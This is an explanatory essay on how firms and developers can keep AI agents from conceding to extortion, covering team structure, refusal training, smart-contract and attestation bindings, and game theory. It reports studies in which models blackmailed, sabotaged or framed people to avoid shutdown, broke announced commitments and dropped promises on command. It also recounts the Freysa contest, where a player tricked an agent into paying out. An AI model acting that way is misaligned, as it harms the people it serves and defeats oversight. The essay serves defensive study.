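Dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but treating a patient cost $4,000, so no program could do both. In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders who had no contact with one another. The researchers usually ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

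With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

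To explain the sepsis gap, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis controlled for these three behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents kept to their own assignments and left the safety of the whole to others. The evidence is correlational, since nobody assigned the behaviours at random, and on the news task the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap.

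Neither requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager nor having agents review each other's work closed the sepsis gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the basic team.

None of these tasks involved a threat, but a negotiator and a payer could fail in much the same way. The negotiator forwards the demand because payments are the payer's job. The payer assumes that the negotiator has vetted the request, and pays. The firm has then conceded without either component deciding that it should. Telling the negotiator to escalate anything worrying may not help, because a similar reporting rule failed in the sepsis teams.

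A firm that splits its agent into a negotiator and a payer should therefore make one component or person responsible for refusing, and give both the negotiator and the payer the refusal policy in writing. It should also send mock extortion messages through the whole chain, because testing the two separately could miss this kind of failure. Whoever is responsible for refusing needs to be able to block any payment, but not to make one. They can check payments against the order records without reading outside messages, which gives a threatener less opportunity to pressure them.

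## Refusal fixed by training

A developer can also train the model to have a disposition, or stable tendency, to refuse threats even when it could concede. In the mail-order firm, such an agent would have working payment credentials and still not pay. A spending limit reduces p, the chance of a concession, to zero for every payment it blocks, but training can only lower p, and developers have to estimate how far from the model's behavior.

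Training can cover concessions that limits miss. A model that has learned not to concede would report a break-in, for example, even if a threatener demanded its silence. It would also refuse to concede through a tool that nobody remembered to restrict. A frightened manager can raise a spending cap in a minute but can't retrain a model before the threatener's deadline. The manager can still order the agent to pay, though, and developers train most models to follow such orders.

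### How developers instil a disposition

Developers usually start from a written description of how the model should behave. For a refusal policy, this would explain what a threat is, why conceding attracts more threats, and which demands the agent should meet anyway, such as a court's. Developers can then have a model write thousands of articles and stories that discuss or illustrate the policy, and train on them as they would on ordinary text. Next, they train the model on worked examples in which an agent responds well to a threat, and it learns to produce similar responses.

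The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model handles many simulated situations, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage could easily teach the model to pay. Suppose the grader scores each episode by how much money the firm has left. On the mail-order figures, the model will then learn to pay if more than one refusal in ten leads to an attack. Refusing is beneficial because it prevents other threats, but the score for a single episode doesn't count them. The developer therefore has to either reward refusal directly or score the model over a series of episodes in which simulated threateners choose their targets by how the model has behaved before.

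A grader must also be able to identify good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried selecting training examples for Claude with the scoring model Anthropic used in reinforcement learning. This worked worse than simply checking that the agent hadn't misbehaved. They think the scoring model was a poor judge of the unusual situations in the examples, and a grader may judge extortion poorly for the same reason.

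### What developers' documents ask for

Someone might threaten to take down a firm's website unless its agent helps break into a hospital's network. The agent should refuse that request from anyone, with or without a threat. If the demand is instead for $10,000, the agent makes payments every day, and the main reason to refuse this one is that paying encourages further threats. Developers' published documents cover wrongful acts much more fully than ransoms.

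*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have. Its hard constraints are a few things Claude should never do, even where it "has somehow been convinced that ethics requires otherwise". Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, however confident it is in its reasoning. If training achieves this, a threatener gains nothing by demanding one of these acts, however much harm it threatens. By publishing the hard constraints, Anthropic has in effect announced a policy of refusing this short list of concessions.

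Outside the list, Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They make an exception where errors would be very serious, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". Extortion fits the last case almost exactly, because if an agent judges each threat on its merits, a threatener can raise H, the harm, until conceding is the less harmful choice. The constitution therefore contains a good argument for a rule about ransoms, but no such rule.

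A deployer could supply the rule by telling its agent never to pay anyone who threatens it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect the reasonable product decisions of the businesses that use it, without asking for justification, so an agent built on Claude would probably comply. The deployer's protection would then depend on how firmly the model follows that instruction under pressure.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm under the new Spec means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. OpenAI sets the boundaries, and businesses and users direct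 the model within them. Paying a ransom from a business's own account need not cross a safety boundary, so this arrangement seems to leave the choice largely to the business. The foreseeable consequences include more threats if the agent pays and an outage if it refuses.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations all favor the same answer. This would be a serious fault in training against threats. An example in which a stranger uses threats to demand a virus teaches the model little about ransoms, because it should refuse that request anyway. A more useful example would make the ransom lawful, within the budget and less than the outage would cost, so that the only reason to refuse is the effect on later threats.

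### How far the training carries

No developer can train a model on every threat it will meet, so the disposition to refuse has to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues studied this for a related misbehaviour. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) did so in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different data.

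| Training data | Size (tokens, or word pieces) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model also reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation made surprisingly little difference. The model's behaviour improved when the examples included reasons. To produce such examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to follow rules it disagreed with. They then deleted the instructions before training on the responses.

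The advice data, in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked as well with far less text, even though it looked nothing like the tests. Most of the effect depended on a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test improved test results more than results on separate audits, so it could hide a remaining problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

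The model in these experiments is a potential blackmailer, not a target of extortion, so the results apply to refusal only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a model trained on a thousand variants of the ransomware email will pass tests made of ransomware emails but may still give in to a supplier who threatens to spread a rumour. Training the model on explanations of why conceding invites threats, and on advising people facing extortion, would probably work better.

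When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the misbehaviour they saw in agents to this gap. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools. A model that has learned to refuse threats only in chat may therefore behave differently once it has a payment tool. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the story called the AI something other than Claude, perhaps because the model fell back on how fiction portrays AIs. Firms often give their agents other names, so they should test each agent under the name and instructions it will actually have.

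Studies of training on documents have produced conflicting results. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and in separate runs the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear after the model's reasoning training. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs. The two studies used different models and documents, and either difference could explain the conflict.

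*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers each devised in up to eight hours. But the agents needed public benchmarks to work towards. The same approach could be used on conceding to threats if someone built a good enough benchmark, and the 101 scenarios that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote would be a start.

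*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that most of the obvious methods carried over badly and a few carried over well. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Developers will therefore learn less from an agent's written reasoning about whether it refused on principle or only because the message looked like one from training.

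Even the best of these rates would not deter everyone. A concession rate of 1% would deter the bluffer in the mail-order case, but deterring a mass mailer would require a rate below 0.1%. A developer could be 95% confident of a rate that low only if the agent faced about 3,000 test threats without conceding, and the tests would have to resemble what real threateners send.

### The Freysa contest

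In November 2024 an AI agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, and the organisers invited the public to try to talk it into handing the money over. Its instructions defined sending the money as failure and included the line "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. One player posed as a security auditor, and another told Freysa that approving the transfer would build trust between humans and AI. The winner got Freysa to send the money, which came to $47,316.05.

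The winning message got Freysa to treat its "approveTransfer" function, which paid money out, as a way to approve money coming in. The player then offered a $100 donation, and Freysa called the function to accept it. The message didn't argue against the rule. Freysa's disposition to refuse to send the money may well have been as strong as ever, but it no longer treated calling the function as sending money.

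Nobody threatened Freysa, its rule was in its instructions rather than its training, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. The case is still useful because the agent kept the power to pay, and the same trick would not have worked on a wallet that could only receive money.

An average concession rate can also mislead. Freysa refused 481 times out of 482, a concession rate of about 0.2%. Each message cost a fee, which began at $10 and rose by 0.78% with each message, so the last one cost about $420. At that price a player needed about a 0.9% chance of success to break even, so a typical message would lose money on average, but the winning message was not typical. People who attack an agent learn from earlier failures and look for the message that works, so the p that matters is the one for the best message anyone can find. Freysa's fees made that search expensive, whereas emailing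 a firm's purchasing agent costs almost nothing.

### Misreading a demand

An agent can also concede because it doesn't recognise a threat. Suppose it pays only 1% of the threats it recognises but misses one in ten, and pays 90% of those as ordinary business. Then

p = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099,

which is barely under the bluffer's limit of 0.1 in the mail-order case. Making the agent perfectly firm against the threats it recognises would lower p only to 0.09. Halving the number it misses would lower p to about 0.055. Past a certain point, then, a developer gains more by teaching the model to recognise threats than by making it more stubborn.

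Threateners will try to avoid triggering the refusal by making the threat look like ordinary business. The agent still has to understand what will happen if it doesn't pay, or the threat has no force, but the threatener will try to present that outcome as a normal business consequence. The extortion message might arrive as an invoice for "traffic protection", with a note that service can't be guaranteed after Friday, or it might imitate a lawyer's letter.

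The opposite error is to refuse an ordinary demand because it looks like a threat. Suppose the firm's agent receives 1,000 demands a year, including bills, price rises, refund claims and official letters, and two are threats. If it mistakes 1% of the others for threats, it wrongly refuses about ten. At $500 each in late fees and lost goodwill, that costs $5,000 a year. If the developer makes the agent more suspicious and the error rate rises to 5%, the cost is $25,000, more than paying both threateners would have cost (though paying would probably have attracted more threats). The $500 average may also be too low, because the legitimate demands that most resemble threats are those with serious consequences, such as a lender's final notice.

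Developers have their own reasons to avoid this error. Askell and colleagues consider excessive caution as real a risk as harmfulness. They also warn that training a model on a narrow rule can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, if they taught Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model that learned to refuse to give in to threats without learning why could become obstinate with suppliers and customers in general.

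Examples alone may not determine which lesson the model learns. Transcripts of an agent refusing extortionists fit the rules "refuse anyone who would harm us only to get paid" and "refuse anyone who applies pressure" equally well. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models trained on identical examples can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different descriptions of their intended behaviour. So a developer could first train the model on documents that explain how threats differ from warnings and hard bargaining, and then on the examples.

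The examples could also come in pairs. In the first example of a pair, the company that hosts the firm's website writes that it will take the site offline on Friday unless it receives $10,000, and the firm's records show three unpaid bills. In the second, the wording is the same but the firm owes the sender nothing. The agent should pay in the first case and refuse in the second. It can tell them apart only by checking the firm's records, so an agent without access to those records would have to guess, however good its training.

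## Whether a threatener can verify that an AI is bound

A binding deters a threatener only if the threatener believes the agent is bound. Suppose the mail-order firm's agent can't pay, but the extortionist puts p, the chance of a concession, at 0.5. The threat then looks profitable. On the figures of the mail-order case, a threatener that carries out its threats will stay away only if it is at least 64% sure that the agent won't pay. A bluffer has to be 90% sure, and a mass mailer 99.9% sure.

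A firm that wasn't bound would also claim to be bound, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A threatener has to establish four things to verify it.

1. The binding exists.
2. It covers the concession the threatener wants. A lock on payments is no obstacle to someone who wants the customer list.
3. Nobody can lift it while the threat lasts.
4. It applies to the system that is actually running. A firm could demonstrate a stubborn agent and put a softer one to work.

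An outsider's chances of checking each point depend heavily on the kind of binding.

| Binding | Exists | Covers this concession | Can't be lifted | Is what runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | If the payment provider confirms it | Only payments through that provider | No, the principal can raise it | If the provider confirms it |
| Negotiator without power to pay | On the firm's word | Other routes to the payer stay hidden | No, the firm can change the set-up | On the firm's word |
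| Trained refusal | Tests give an estimate | Only for the kinds of demand tested | No, and some agents can be talked round | Unclear without attestation |
| Smart contract | Yes | Only for assets it holds | Yes, if it has no upgrade route | Yes |
| Attested program | Yes, if the chip is sound | Whatever only that program can release | Depends on its terms | Yes |

### A wallet that stays shut until January

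Smart contracts are the easiest bindings to check, because the contract and the money it controls are both on a blockchain, which is a public ledger. The simplest useful kind is a time lock, which stops anyone from spending certain coins before a set date. *BIP 65*, a Bitcoin standard on bips.dev, defines one and suggests using it to reduce the risk of duress or confiscation.

Suppose the mail-order firm keeps a reserve of $50,000 in bitcoin and wants it out of reach until the busy season ends.

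1. The firm creates a private key for signing payments, and a matching public key.
2. It writes a spending condition that contains an expiry date, 2 January, and a hash of the public key.
3. It sends the coins to this condition, and the network records the transfer.
4. In December the extortion message arrives, and the agent signs a payment of $10,000. Each payment has a field for the earliest time at which it may enter the ledger. If the field shows a time before 2 January, the network's computers reject the payment. If the agent enters 2 January, the payment is valid but can't enter the ledger until then.
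5. From 2 January, the firm can spend the coins with an ordinary signature.

The date has to be part of the condition on the coins. Signing a payment that becomes valid only in January would prove nothing, because the firm might also have signed another payment without a date.

Anyone can look up the amount and the date on the ledger without trusting the firm. Some wallets put only a hash of the condition there, so the firm has to publish the condition itself. The threatener still doesn't have to trust the firm, because they can hash the published condition and check that it matches the hash on the ledger.

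But a time lock only delays payment. The agent can sign a payment dated 2 January and hand it over in December. The threatener takes some risk in accepting it, since the firm could spend the coins elsewhere first, but it can wait if an attack in January would do as much damage. A time lock is therefore useful against a threat to take down the website in the busiest week, but much less so against a threat to publish stolen files, which the threatener can carry out at any time.

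A firm that has to keep paying its suppliers can't freeze all its money, but it could put the money in a contract on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs. The contract would hold a list of the suppliers' addresses and send money only to those. If the agent tried to pay the threatener, the transaction would fail.

This is harder to check than a date. The ledger stores the contract as bytecode, which is meant for machines, and nobody can recover the original source code from it. Sourcify's *What is source code verification?* describes the usual solution, in which the firm publishes the source code and anyone can compile it and compare the result with the bytecode on the ledger. A match shows that the published code is the contract's source code, but the threatener still has to read it and look for ways out of the commitment.

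One way out of the commitment is to upgrade the contract. *Upgrading smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, explains that nobody can change a deployed contract, but its owner may be able to change which code runs when people use it. For example, a fixed contract can pass every call to a second contract that contains the rules, and the owner can replace the second contract. A threatener that read only the rules would wrongly think the list of suppliers was permanent.

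In an extreme case, a blockchain's users can agree to change the ledger. In June 2016 an attacker drained more than four million ether, then worth about $60 million, from a venture fund called The DAO. Ethereum changed its code in response and split into two blockchains (Landis and Schwartzbach 2023, *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*). Nobody would do this to help one firm pay a ransom, so a threatener can probably ignore the possibility.

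### Other funds and side contracts

A locked wallet binds only the coins in it. The firm may also have a bank account, an insurer and a customer list, none of which appear on the ledger, and the ledger can't show that the firm has no other wallet. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies security problems like this one, where an attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's choice but not others. The mail-order firm can use the locked wallet to prove that it won't pay from its reserve, but not that it won't pay from another source.

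The firm could try to close this gap with a deposit that a smart contract destroys if the firm pays a ransom. But the contract can respond only to what is on the ledger, so a bank transfer wouldn't trigger it unless somebody reported the transfer. The threatener could bribe or deceive whoever makes the reports.

A second contract can also undo the first. If a contract owns the time-locked wallet, it can sell the right to January's money today, at a discount, and the firm can pay the threatener with the proceeds. Landis and Schwartzbach use the term "side contract" for a contract that a player deploys to act for it in another game. They point out that designers usually analyse a smart contract as if players could only make the moves it offers, and forget that players can deploy their own contracts.

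Two published contracts for online sales do nearly the same job, but one has a weakness that the other resists. A seller can use a side contract to force the buyer to reject goods that have already arrived, so that the buyer loses a deposit. A computer can efficiently check for this weakness when there are two players and both see every move, but no efficient method is known for the general problem. A threatener may therefore find it harder to verify that an AI has no way around its commitment than to read the commitment itself.

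### The same devices make threats credible

A threatener can use smart contracts too. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) shows that letting one player deploy a contract is equivalent to letting that player move first and commit. As with Schelling's bargainers, whichever side commits first then has the advantage.

A contract can also depend on other contracts, so the threatener could commit to attacking any firm that locks its wallet after a certain date. Locking the wallet would then cost the firm 100, so the firm would do better to leave the money within reach and pay.

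A contract can do harm by paying people, though it can't take down a website. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extortionist who threatens to reward somebody else. Suppose the mail-order firm is about to buy stock in an auction on a ledger. Its only rival doesn't plan to bid, and a bid from the rival would raise the firm's price by 30 thousand. The extortionist deploys a contract that will pay the rival 6 thousand for bidding, and offers to cancel it for 10 thousand. If the firm refuses, the extortionist loses 6 thousand and gains nothing, so the firm would not believe an ordinary promise to pay the rival. The contract makes the promise believable because the payment is automatic.

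Courts don't help people make threats credible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The essay predicts that cooperative commitments will generally be easier to make than threats, because verifying a commitment often requires some effort from both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help. It makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which work well for destructive threats but can't express a complicated trade agreement.

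### Proof that a program is running

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running on someone else's computer. The chip's maker puts a secret key in each processor. When the computer loads a program, the processor computes a hash of it. The outsider sends a random number, which prevents the reuse of an old answer, and the processor signs it together with the hash. The outsider checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the published program.

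*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes using attestation to bind AI agents. The agent works inside an "Airlock", a sealed environment that holds the money, documents or passwords the contract covers. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is correct.

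In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a trip and get a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent tries to, but the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't an approved recipient. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions about the system hold, no agent can break the contract, even if it tries to.

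The mail-order firm could use a similar contract to limit payments to ten suppliers and prevent any customer records from leaving. This contract would cover more than a smart contract can, since an Airlock can control documents and bookings as well as money on a ledger. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that such commitments could also make threats more credible, and suggest that certain contracts might need extra approval.

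Although attestation shows that an Airlock is running, it doesn't show that the firm has no second agent outside it. The limit on payments holds only if the bank accepts instructions only from the Airlock, which the threatener would have to confirm with the bank. When the firm binds its own agent, it is also the only party to the contract, so the terms must prevent the firm from ending it early. The whole check also relies on the chip, because anyone who extracted its secret key could sign false reports.

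The refusal policy is also hard to write as a precise clause, because applying "never concede to a threat" requires judgment in a way that "pay only these ten suppliers" does not. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert for such questions, for instance a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as true. They warn that how the evidence is presented could influence the expert. A threatener could exploit this by presenting its demand as an invoice.

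Attestation can also identify the model inside an agent, because a file of weights (the numbers learned in training) has a hash like any other file. The agent's operator can instead use cryptography to prove that a given answer came from given weights. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that this worked for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. The operator could also ask an intermediary to vouch for the model, but Sun and colleagues warn that the intermediary could take bribes to lie, and that no single agent could prove it had done so.

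### Reading, simulating and testing a model

A threatener who knows which model is running still doesn't know whether it will refuse. If the program is short, the threatener can find out by reading the code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. If the target's program were a single line refusing every demand, the threatener's program could read that line and drop the threat. In the experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played by writing their strategies in Python, which people can audit. An agent could likewise let a short published program determine its replies to threats, and attestation could show that the agent uses that program.

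A trained disposition to refuse threats is spread over billions of weights, and nobody can find it by reading them. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, early discussions of AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would inspect each other's source code, but systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque as brains. The essay adds that researchers still can't predict the behaviour of a roundworm with 302 neurons. A commenter on the essay objects that researchers know only how the worm's neurons connect, not how strong the connections are, whereas anyone who has a model's file can read all its weights.

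Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, may eventually help. But as the essay notes, someone who understands an agent's decisions in general may still be unable to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation. The commenter who raised the roundworm objection is more optimistic, and suggests that an advanced AI may be better at scrutinising another AI's network than the other is at hiding its intentions.

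Someone who has the weights can also simulate the agent. Another commenter proposes that two AIs that can't interpret each other could run copies of each other in invented situations, such as one with an opportunity for betrayal, and watch what the copies do. A threatener with the weights and instructions of the firm's agent could send it ten thousand threats in private. This would measure p quite well, but it would also let the threatener search for a message that works, as the players of the Freysa contest did at much greater cost. A firm that lets others inspect its agent, to prove that the agent refuses threats, may therefore help someone find a threat that works.

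Most threateners will have less access than this. Duclaux and colleagues consider it more realistic for an agent to be able to query another model without seeing its weights, or to know only the model's family. The threatener can then test the agent only by sending it messages, and can't be sure that the same model will answer next week or that a person won't take over when the demand is serious.

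Tests with small demands are also weak evidence about how an agent responds to large ones. Suppose one kind of agent never pays, and another refuses any demand below $100,000 but pays larger ones when the harm is great enough. Both will refuse 3,000 test demands for $10,000 each, so the tests can't distinguish between them. A threatener that thought the two kinds equally likely before the tests should still think so afterward. Testing with a demand for $1 million is difficult because the agent has to believe that the harm is real, and making it believable may take as many resources as a real threat.

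*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes a similar point about honesty. If the stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A commenter replies that if low-stakes honesty is such weak evidence, fewer agents will bother to fake it, which makes it stronger evidence again. This would help a threatener only if an agent had much to lose by faking, and an agent that can easily bear the consequences of refusing small demands does not.

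Experiments with current models also suggest that behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to behaviour in another. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models played six repeated games in which each player made a private plan, announced a move and then acted. The same model could keep its word every time in one game and break it almost every time in another. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan. Models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding or as empty talk. A threatener therefore can't rely on an agent's announcement that it never gives in to threats, even if the agent has kept its word elsewhere.

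Trained agents may also be easy to release from a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace chat, where only the person who had received a promise was entitled to release the agent from it. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. A threatener that knew of this weakness might pose as a manager and announce that an agent's refusal policy no longer applied, although such a policy differs from a promise to a colleague.

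### When the check is slightly wrong

All these checks can give a wrong answer, and even a small error rate can matter. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side observes the commitment with slight noise.

Suppose that binding itself costs the mail-order firm $1,000 in lost flexibility. If threatened, an unbound firm pays, while a bound firm refuses and the threatener carries out its threat. The results, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

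| | Threatener stays away | Threatener threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is bound | Firm −1, threatener 0 | Firm −101, threatener −5 |
| Firm is unbound | Firm 0, threatener 0 | Firm −10, threatener 9 |

If the threatener's check is always right, the firm should bind itself. The threatener then stays away, and the firm loses 1 instead of 10.

Now suppose the check is wrong 1% of the time, and everyone is certain the firm will bind itself. If the check shows an unbound firm, the threatener will conclude that the result is wrong and stay away. The firm can therefore skip the binding and save 1. The threatener can foresee this, so it cannot stay certain that the firm will bind itself. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither side chooses at random, is for the firm to stay unbound and the threatener to make the threat regardless of what the check shows. The firm loses 10, as it would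 if binding were impossible.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) replied that this conclusion depends on excluding random choices. The game Bagwell analysed also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise, and when there is little noise its outcome is close to the outcome under perfect observation. In the mail-order example, the firm binds itself 99.4% of the time. The threatener stays away if the check shows that the firm is bound, and threatens about 11% of the time if it doesn't. An unbound firm then faces threats just often enough to cancel what it saves by not binding itself. The firm loses about 1.1 on average, hardly more than with a perfect check.

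But this equilibrium disappears if the check is wrong more than about 8% of the time, because too many bound firms then look unbound and suffer an outage. The limit depends on the payoffs. Turocy (2016) calculated in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that the observation in Bagwell's own example can be wrong up to a quarter of the time. A reading from a public ledger would easily be accurate enough for the mail-order firm, but a guess from a few test messages might not be.

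The pure equilibrium still exists alongside the mixed one, and game theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of how players choose between equilibria, which selects the mixed one. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, called an earlier version of this theory unusual because it favours an equilibrium where players would lose nothing by deviating over one where each player would lose by deviating. They studied a monopolist that may be able to commit to fighting any company that enters its markets. If observation is slightly noisy and random commitments are not allowed, every company enters and the monopolist never fights.

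Laboratory subjects behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a similar game over five rounds, with 20 first movers in each version. When the second mover's information was wrong 1% of the time, the number of first movers who committed rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. So the commitment kept much of its value, but the students needed practice to discover this. A threatener that tries each firm only once may not get that practice.

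Bagwell's argument also depends on binding having some drawback for the firm. If it had none, the firm would gain nothing by secretly staying unbound. A firm that wants its binding to be credible therefore has a reason to choose one that interferes as little as possible with ordinary business.

### Threateners that decline to look

A threatener may not check at all. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover's choice leads to the same outcome as if the choice couldn't be observed. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. If the threatener is sure that the firm has bound itself, it has no reason to check, and then the firm has no need to bind itself. The result weakens if the players make mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds that commitment can keep its full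 value in some contests if the second mover can choose how precisely to observe, at a cost.

Whether a threatener checks for a binding depends partly on how much it could save by checking. A mass mailer that spends $10 on each threat and never carries it out saves at most $10 by learning that a firm can't pay, so it won't spend $50 on reading a contract. The threatener in the mail-order case loses $5,000 when it threatens a bound firm. If it thinks half of all firms are bound, a perfect check is worth $2,500 to it. Verifiable bindings will therefore influence careful threateners with expensive threats much more than mass mailers.

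A threatener that wants to avoid the effort of inspecting an agent's binding may instead rely on what it already knows, such as the agent's reputation or the type of agent the firm uses. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs may even prefer this less detailed information, because an AI that responds to every detail of another's commitments is easier to exploit. If everyone knew that a threatener never inspected bindings, no firm could expect to influence it by binding itself. A firm with an unusually strong binding would then get no more protection than other firms with the same type of agent.

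### Two demands for 60%

Checking also takes time, so DiGiovanni's two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource. If the first AI locks in its demand on Monday and the second verifies this before acting, the second can settle for 40%. But if verification takes two days and the second AI locks in its own demand on Tuesday, the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down. This can happen even when both commitments are credible and both AIs might have preferred 40% to a conflict, because each AI learns of the other's commitment only after making its own.

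Suppose two AIs each lock in a demand at a random moment within the same ten days, and verification takes one day. The chance that they act within a day of each other, and so collide, is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If verification takes an hour, the chance falls below 1%. But real AIs wouldn't choose their moments at random. Each gains by being first, so both may act as early as possible, which would make a collision more likely.

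Each AI could instead make its demand conditional, asking for 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this would always solve the problem. An AI may still make an unconditional demand, reasoning that the other AI would demand more if it saw that the first would back down.

A public ledger could show which contract came first, and contracts could be written to give way to any earlier one. But someone has to decide the order in which new transactions enter the ledger. Sun and colleagues describe how those who assemble a blockchain's blocks can see other people's transactions in advance and insert their own ahead of them. An AI that bribed one of these people could learn of its rival's demand before it took effect and have its own demand recorded first.

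The mail-order firm faces the same problem if it locks its wallet in the week of an attack, because an extortionist that has already set up an automatic attack may not check the ledger again before the deadline.

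## One refusal policy shared by many copies

A threatener that never inspects a binding may still know how earlier targets responded. If they all refused, it may expect the next one to refuse too. Economists call this a reputation for toughness, and they found it hard to explain why a rational threatener should take it into account.

### The chain-store game

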